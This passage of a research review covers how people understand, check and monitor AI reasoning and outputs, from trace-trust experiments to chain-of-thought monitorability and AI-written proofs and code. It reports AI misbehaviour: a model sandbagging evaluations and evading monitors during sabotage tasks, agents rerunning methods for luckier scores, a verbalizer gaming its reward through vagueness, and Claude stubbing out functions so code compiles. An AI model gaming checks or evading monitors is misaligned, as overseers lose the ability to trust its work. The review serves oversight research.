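Experiments with the open model Qwen3-8B support part of this objection. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal things the model has picked up but can't report. They asked Qwen to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the text itself. So the descriptions contain useful information, at least for a model of this size. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone.

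All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstructions kept getting closer to the originals, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and the methods Qwen used on math problems. The verbalizer can raise its score by repeating the text word for word, which leaves less room in the description for the model's reasoning.

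For the last 50 training steps, Bazzani and Mossing had another model check the verbalizer's descriptions against the text, rewarding true statements and penalising false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, with little harm to most other measures. But when they applied the reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid penalties by being vague.

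## Explanations and reasoning traces as a means of human understanding

Most people who use a language model see its answer, often with an explanation or some version of the reasoning trace, but never a description of its activations. Readers may like the explanation or trace and find it clear. They may also get better at telling whether the answer is right, or learn enough from it to do a similar task without the model. These effects don't always occur together. For example, someone can find an explanation of a tax bill clear but fail to notice that it uses last year's rates, and be unable to work out the next bill alone.

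### What readers like

Bhambri and colleagues, three of whose four student models learned most from DeepSeek-R1's long traces, also showed the traces to people. They recruited 100 raters online, 25 for each of four kinds of trace. Each rater read five questions about facts that overlap in time, with the answers and traces, and gave scores from 1 to 5:

| | R1's traces | Summaries of them | Explanations written afterwards | Traces built by rule |
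|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's traces were the hardest to follow, and the rule-generated traces were the easiest, although the student models had learned the least from them. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose traces for their effect on models and write separate explanations for people.

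The study covers only one type of question, and each takes just one or two facts to answer. A long trace adds little there, but on a hard mathematics problem a summary might leave out the step a reader needs. The raters also reported only their impressions, and nobody tested whether they had understood the reasoning or could spot a mistake in it.

Readers can prefer a format that does not help them find mistakes. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model divide its solutions to school arithmetic problems into self-contained steps, with links between steps that depend on each other. Eighty people then checked four solutions each, two of them wrong, in either this structured format or an ordinary trace. The structured version was rated easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful. But its readers judged 62%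 of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 13 of its 37 readers ever caught a mistake in a first answer, compared with 24 of the 43 who saw the ordinary trace. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer layout.

### Judging whether an answer is right

An explanation helps people judge if it leads them to accept more right answers, fewer wrong ones, or both. A simple measure is

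discrimination = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

A text that is merely persuasive raises both shares equally and leaves the difference unchanged.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who had little besides the explanation to go on. The participants were high-school graduates, who judged R1's answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. With 25 people in each group, the results were (in percent, with the difference in percentage points):

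| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Answer and R1's trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Answer and a summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

Readers of traces accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, although according to the paper's abstract, traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. The paper's measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was also lower with traces (41.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%). Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 percentage points. Each group judged roughly 100 wrong answers, so a difference of less than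 about 14 points could easily be chance. The advantage of presenting both sides is therefore also uncertain.

The participants' own ratings give a better reason for concern. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. R1's confusing traces tended to accompany its wrong answers, so confusion was a useful warning. If a developer made every trace read smoothly, users might lose that warning.

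Participants also rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and the trace least helpful, even though R1 wrote the trace before answering and another model wrote the argument afterwards.

### When the reader knows something the model does not

An overseer often has information that the model lacks, such as an impression from a meeting. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether people still use such information after reading a model's reasoning. They had 752 people act as hiring managers. For each candidate, the participants made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. A formula determined the correct decision from scores for education, experience and personality fit.

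In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the model both had only the scores for education and experience. In the next 20, the participants also saw the score for personality fit, which counted most. The researchers told them that the model did not have it.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the model, first 20 rounds | Agreement, next 20 rounds | Gain in accuracy from the extra score |
|---|---|---|---|
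| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People relied less on the model once they knew more than it did, but seeing its reasoning made this adjustment smaller. The brief version had nearly the same effect as the extensive one, so shortening a trace may not solve the problem. The loss of 3.2 points was small, about two-thirds of one decision out of 20. Part of the loss may come from a higher starting point, because the reasoning had modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds.

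### Why explanations helped on law-school questions

The clearest benefit comes from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), whose questions ask readers to analyse short written arguments. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 university students answered ten such questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was wrong on four. The researchers counted an error as corrected only if the student rejected the model's answer and chose the right one. These are the results for four groups of 20 (in percent):

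| What students saw | Agreed when the model was right | Corrected the model's errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| The answer and the model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| The answer and the model's probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

Only the group with the model's explanations did better than the model alone, which scored 60%. Even these students failed to correct more than half of its errors.

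The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a grid. Among 100 participants, those who saw a model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, though the differences between these groups were not statistically significant. In a smaller experiment, 27 people first solved puzzles alone, then saw the model's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

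The difference probably depends partly on how easily readers can check the explanation against the task material. An LSAT question contains the whole argument, so a reader can compare each claim in the explanation with the text. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate words back into shapes. In the hiring task, the model's reasoning could contain nothing about the missing score, so even a careful reader got no help in weighing it.

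The results from the science problems don't clearly fit this pattern. Participants who said they could not solve a problem judged correctly 46.7% of the time with the answer alone and 58.9% with a trace. Those who said they already knew the answer judged correctly 80.0% of the time without a trace and 63.6% with one. So the trace seemed to help the people least able to check it. But these subgroups are small, and a reader can sometimes notice that a trace is confused without being able to solve the problem.

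Cohen and colleagues used ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzle explanations, so the model and the quality of its explanations changed along with the task. They say their experiments can't separate the effects of these changes. Palod's group asked people to judge whether an answer was correct, while Cohen's group also required them to find the right one. The hiring study measured how far people followed a model that was missing information. None of these studies tested what people had learned from an explanation once it was taken away.

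### Doing the task without the model

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had to solve new puzzles unaided, but that study had no control group. Ai and colleagues included one in their September 2025 study, in which they tried to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible.

The best test splits the possible faults into equal halves. If a test puts a share p of them on one side, and all are equally likely, the information it provides on average is

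H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A test that splits eight possible faults into two groups of four provides 1 bit of information, and one that separates a single fault from the other seven provides 0.54 bits. The researchers scored each choice of test this way, scaling the scores so that the best available test got 1.

A program learned the strategy as a set of logical rules. Language models turned the rules into English explanations, and a panel of models graded them. The researchers then checked the best-rated explanations for mistakes. Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 62 studied these explanations, 42 studied short ones by human experts, and 40 practised with feedback but no explanation. All of them then chose tests for new circuits and for two related problems: finding a clog in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

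The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three problems. The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first test question. In this subgroup, people with the experts' explanations did better on circuits than either other group, by about one standard deviation. The model-written explanations still gave no advantage over practice alone. The researchers call the subgroup analysis exploratory. Dividing participants in several ways makes chance findings more likely, so another trial is needed to confirm the benefit of the experts' explanations.

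The experts' explanations were brief and focused on the rule for choosing a test. The models' explanations were longer and more detailed, and the grading models preferred them. This agrees with Ai's earlier idea of a cognitive window, which is that an explanation is of little use if it takes more effort to absorb than the problem takes to solve.

### Teaching through conversation

All these explanations were fixed texts, whereas a good teacher finds out what a student already knows and adjusts. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model do the same when it explains itself. In agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative in a conversation and keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands. The user should come away with the answer and a better understanding of the model.

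One of the paper's examples builds on the chess research. A language model with AlphaZero's skill might discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It could then introduce a new concept, set puzzles slightly beyond what the player can solve alone, and answer questions. In another example, a model trained on a project's code, experiments and discussions helps developers see patterns they have missed. Both examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment.

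The method depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues warn that it may miss important behaviour in a model that deliberately misleads its user, and they consider direct inspection of a model's internals better for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two in what they call open-model surgery, in which researchers would change the model's activations during the conversation and ask it to explain the effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it does not control.

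Even with a cooperative model, there are several objections:

- A model that understands its user better could also become better at deceiving that user.
- The model needs an accurate picture of itself, and nobody has an established way to give it one.
- People may hand decisions to AI systems because competition rewards it, even if they understand the consequences. Explanations don't change that incentive, though they may make it cheaper to keep a person involved.

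The approach is also hard to evaluate because each person's replies change the explanation they get. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for human learners, though models' ratings were unreliable in the circuit study.

### Training models to write reasoning that others can check

Developers can also train a model for legibility, so that a reader can easily check what it writes. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics with a prover–verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for wrong ones that do. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution, using the known answers, and the game repeats. Training on sneaky solutions makes the verifier less likely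 to accept a solution just because it looks convincing, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that a weaker reader can check.

As training progressed, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, which became clearer, and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, whose errors became more persuasive. Training only for correct answers made solutions harder to check. The game requires problems with known answers, at least during training.

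A newer method, which Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, needs neither known answers nor a verifier. It rewards traces that are informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information:

I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

Here H is uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose a model complies with half of a set of dangerous requests and refuses the other half. Someone who has not read the traces has one bit of uncertainty about whether the model complied with each request. The mutual information is zero if the traces don't help predict the decision, and one bit if they always reveal it.

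The researchers tested the method on three models whose traces had become less useful to monitors. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to hide things from a monitor, and the third had changed after fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The method improved all three. Because no monitor is used in training, the model gets no direct reward for fooling one. But mutual information measures only how well a trace predicts the output. A private code that matched the output perfectly would score as well as plain English, so the method still needs tests with human readers.

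### Traces as a window for overseers

A trace can be useful for oversight even if it teaches the reader nothing. If an agent's trace contains a plan to get around a restriction, a person or another model can detect it before the agent acts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers use traces this way alongside other safety methods. They acknowledged that this would miss some misbehaviour, and warned that changes in how developers build models could make traces less useful.

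Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Reading traces works best if the model can't do hard tasks without writing out its reasoning, and can't easily control what the trace reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little such control.

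OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its newest model as of September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning traces and less likely to include incriminating information in them. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The model card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

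These findings come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions, and saw no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The company therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning, but it says auditors still need methods that don't depend on reading traces.

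OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) identified some factors that affect how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning trace. Better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes let a model do more without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give it more control over the trace. A developer who trains a successor on earlier models' text may therefore make that successor harder to monitor. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but they expect monitoring through traces to get harder as models become more capable.

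Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs text through some of the same layers repeatedly, which allows more computation before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts also feared other companies would take this technique further, until people could no longer read any of the reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

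A readable trace can also mislead an automated monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model looked for violations by another. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of cases or explain the drop, and both models came from the same family, so they may share blind spots. The article also mentions other experiments in which the trace helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

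## Taking over proofs, research and code that models produce

People increasingly receive finished work from models, such as a proof, a research paper or a large program. They may have to check, use and later change it, often without help from the model that made it. Sometimes they only need to know that the work is correct, but in other cases someone has to understand why it is correct.

An example from arithmetic shows the difference. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The core of a proof is that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². A picture shows why this works. If n² dots are arranged in a square, adding a border of 2n + 1 dots along two sides makes the next larger square. Someone who has seen the picture can try the same thing with a cube, where the extra layer contains 3n² + 3n + 1 dots, and discover that 1 + 7 + 19 = 3³. A computer's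 confirmation of the first formula would not have suggested the second.

### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or a model writes out the definitions, the statement and the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from those axioms, barring a bug in the kernel, so readers don't have to trust the author or follow the argument.

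They do have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For instance, when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction may differ from the one a mathematician had in mind. A statement can also be true only because its conditions contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows.

Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the proof, so formal checking saves a lot of work. But the kernel checks every step the same way, so it doesn't identify the one new idea among thousands of routine steps or show whether that idea would work on another problem.

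### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time. At an assumed one week per manuscript, one referee would need almost 14 years to review them all.

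Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that 300 results were formalised. OpenAI acknowledged that proofs without a formal check might contain errors, and some did. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, but it would not detect a missing citation or a hypothesis that made the theorem less interesting than the paper claimed.

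Some of the papers were also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. OpenAI published summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name, so readers who get stuck can't ask the model that wrote the proof.

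Before this release, 25 leading mathematicians argued in an open letter that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their warning that ideas from AI need willing mathematicians to develop them and pass them on. After the release, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, urged others to stop working with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

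The letter leaves open the possibility that people can learn from machine proofs. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, released in May, had inspired further work by August. How people prepare the results may affect how much others can learn from them. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people wrote the manuscripts for the ten results in the August release with the model's help, and the model then formalised them. This would be much harder to do for hundreds of results.

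### Alignment research with a score to improve

Empirical research has no equivalent of the Lean kernel, but results on some research problems can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. The behaviours included deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

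For each test, the researchers measured how far a method moved the model from its untrained score toward a perfect score, as a fraction of the gap between the two. This is similar to the performance gap recovered. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score 0, although its ordinary average would be 0.33.

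For every method, the agents submitted the code and a mini-paper giving the motivation, related work, training objective, data and settings. They wrote the mini-paper before training and could not change it after seeing the results. One monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or a stronger teacher. Another rejected the method if the paper left out an important detail or didn't match the code. A separate program tested the trained model, partly on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

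The leading method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten behaviours, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts.

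Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the gain. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would look about 5 points better than it was. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these an agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The unseen benchmark is a better guide because the agents could not repeatedly try to improve their scores on it.

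The mini-papers are supposed to let people understand the methods and develop them further. The main results include no test of whether anyone could explain why a method worked or adapt it to a new problem. Applying the methods to larger models shows that people can reuse the code, which requires much less understanding. The methods also grew more complex during each run, according to the model that rated them.

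The agents learned from each other's work. With a forum where they could share results, they closed 23.3% of the gap on flattery, compared with 17.1% without it, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. The researchers also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model. This is a promising case of a weaker model helping to train a stronger one, but the agent had been optimising for that same audit.

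### Research without a score

Agents based on the same Claude model did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six days to answer each of the central questions of two unpublished papers, with $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments. The unpublished papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

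The agents handled the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and supplied a script that reproduced all their results. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests and drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. Other models that reviewed the work found many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research.

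The first drafts were so hard to follow that the researchers asked for more accessible versions. One reviewer still called the new versions "dense and heavily hedged". The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers, who had their own approaches to the same questions, knew that AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers should mostly disregard a paper's prose, because polished text no longer shows that someone did careful work. This seems right about polish, but the two rejected papers show that models don't always write clearly. Someone who plans to continue the research still needs a readable account of it.

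When work is hard to check, the danger is that a convincing result may contain an error nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research faces this danger. Even if the AI agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, they and their human supervisors could miss the same systematic errors, and a developer could then be confident in a model that is not safe.

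Companies are already delegating a good deal of research to AI models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This category, which Anthropic calls AL4, covers work done under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the figure doesn't measure how well the supervisors understand the work.

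### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

Software companies have the same problem on a larger scale. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code:

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
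|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of changes roughly tripled, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Only part of the extra output was due to AI. In the researchers' preferred comparison, AI use accounted for a rise of about 46% in output per developer, though they could not fully separate its effect from other differences.

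The share of changes that developers later undid stayed about the same. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the share doesn't capture every defect, and it doesn't measure outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. Colleagues who review a change also learn how that part of the program works, and a company can lose this benefit without any increase in undone changes.

Faster writing also has a limited effect if people still review everything. If writing takes 60% of a project's time and review takes 40%, making the writing instantaneous would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. In June, Anthropic said that human review had become the bottleneck in its programming, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

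### Porting Bun

In May 2026, a team used tests and reviews by models in place of most human review when moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to use Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude did this in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is an insider's account.

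Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide for the other agents. One agent translated each file, and two others reviewed it for mistakes. The reviewers saw the new code without the translator's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that the compiler had accepted even though it released memory that another part of the program was still using.

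When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which contains about a million assertions and is written in TypeScript, so it could run on both versions. Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which is evidence that the new version was in everyday use.

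Sumner also asked for a close translation that kept the original structure, so that his team could still maintain the program. The team already understood the Zig version, and much of that knowledge applied to the new one. If a model had designed an equally good program from scratch, the team would have had much more to learn.

### When tests can replace understanding

Tests worked well for Bun because the old program already defined the right behaviour. They can also be enough for a calculation or a file conversion, if they cover the situations that matter and users will notice a failure before it does much harm.

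Passing many tests still leaves some uncertainty. If a program fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. A perfect score on 1,000 tests is therefore decent evidence that the program fails less than 0.3% of the time. At a million uses a day, that could still mean almost 3,000 failures. This calculation holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use, and tests that programmers write by hand are not.

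Adding reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the bugs independently, together they miss 4%, but if they always miss the same ones, they still miss 20%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found a similar overlap in reviews of scientific papers, where pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers.

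Tests can't replace understanding when people don't yet know what to test for. An engineer who adds a feature needs to know which parts of the program depend on the code she is changing. When a program fails in an unfamiliar way, someone has to work out the cause before they can write a test for it. A mathematician who wants to use a proof's method on another problem also has to understand the proof, since the kernel's check covers only the original statement.

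### Whether programmers learn from code that AI writes

Programmers may not acquire this understanding if AI does the work while they are learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant, and all knew that a quiz would follow.

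According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging, the skill people need most when they check a model's code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance. People without AI ran into more errors with the library, which may have helped them learn how it worked.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose how to use it, so the more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what participants would have learned over several months.

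An earlier experiment with beginners, reported in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no such loss. Those who had trained with a code generator did about as well without it as those who had never used one, and slightly but not significantly better a week later. Their training included changing code by hand, which may have made them read what the generator produced. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that people perform better while using AI but that their ability afterwards is unchanged or reduced, and that the result depends heavily on how they use it.

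### System cards and risk reports

Most overseers never see a model's code or training data, so they rely on documents the developer writes. A system card or model card describes a model's abilities, test results, known faults and safeguards. A risk report uses such evidence to argue that the remaining risks are acceptable. Unlike a skill document, neither is meant to pass on the abilities it describes.

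These documents can contain information that reflects badly on the developer, as when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. They can also omit important information. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Sol's 81-page system card omits this, although an overseer would want to know that a model can help train other models.

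Outside readers can repeat some tests on a released model, but they usually can't check claims about training, such as Google's statement that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified version of an earlier model. They also can't tell from a published score how many set-ups the developer tried, or whether it left out a test with a worse result. The set-up can change scores enormously, as it did for Qwen3.5-4B on ALFWorld.

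A low score is especially hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to bring it out, or the model may have held back, as Astra could when told to evade monitoring. To judge a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, an outside evaluator therefore needs access to the model and to the full records of the developer's tests, including tests left out of the card.
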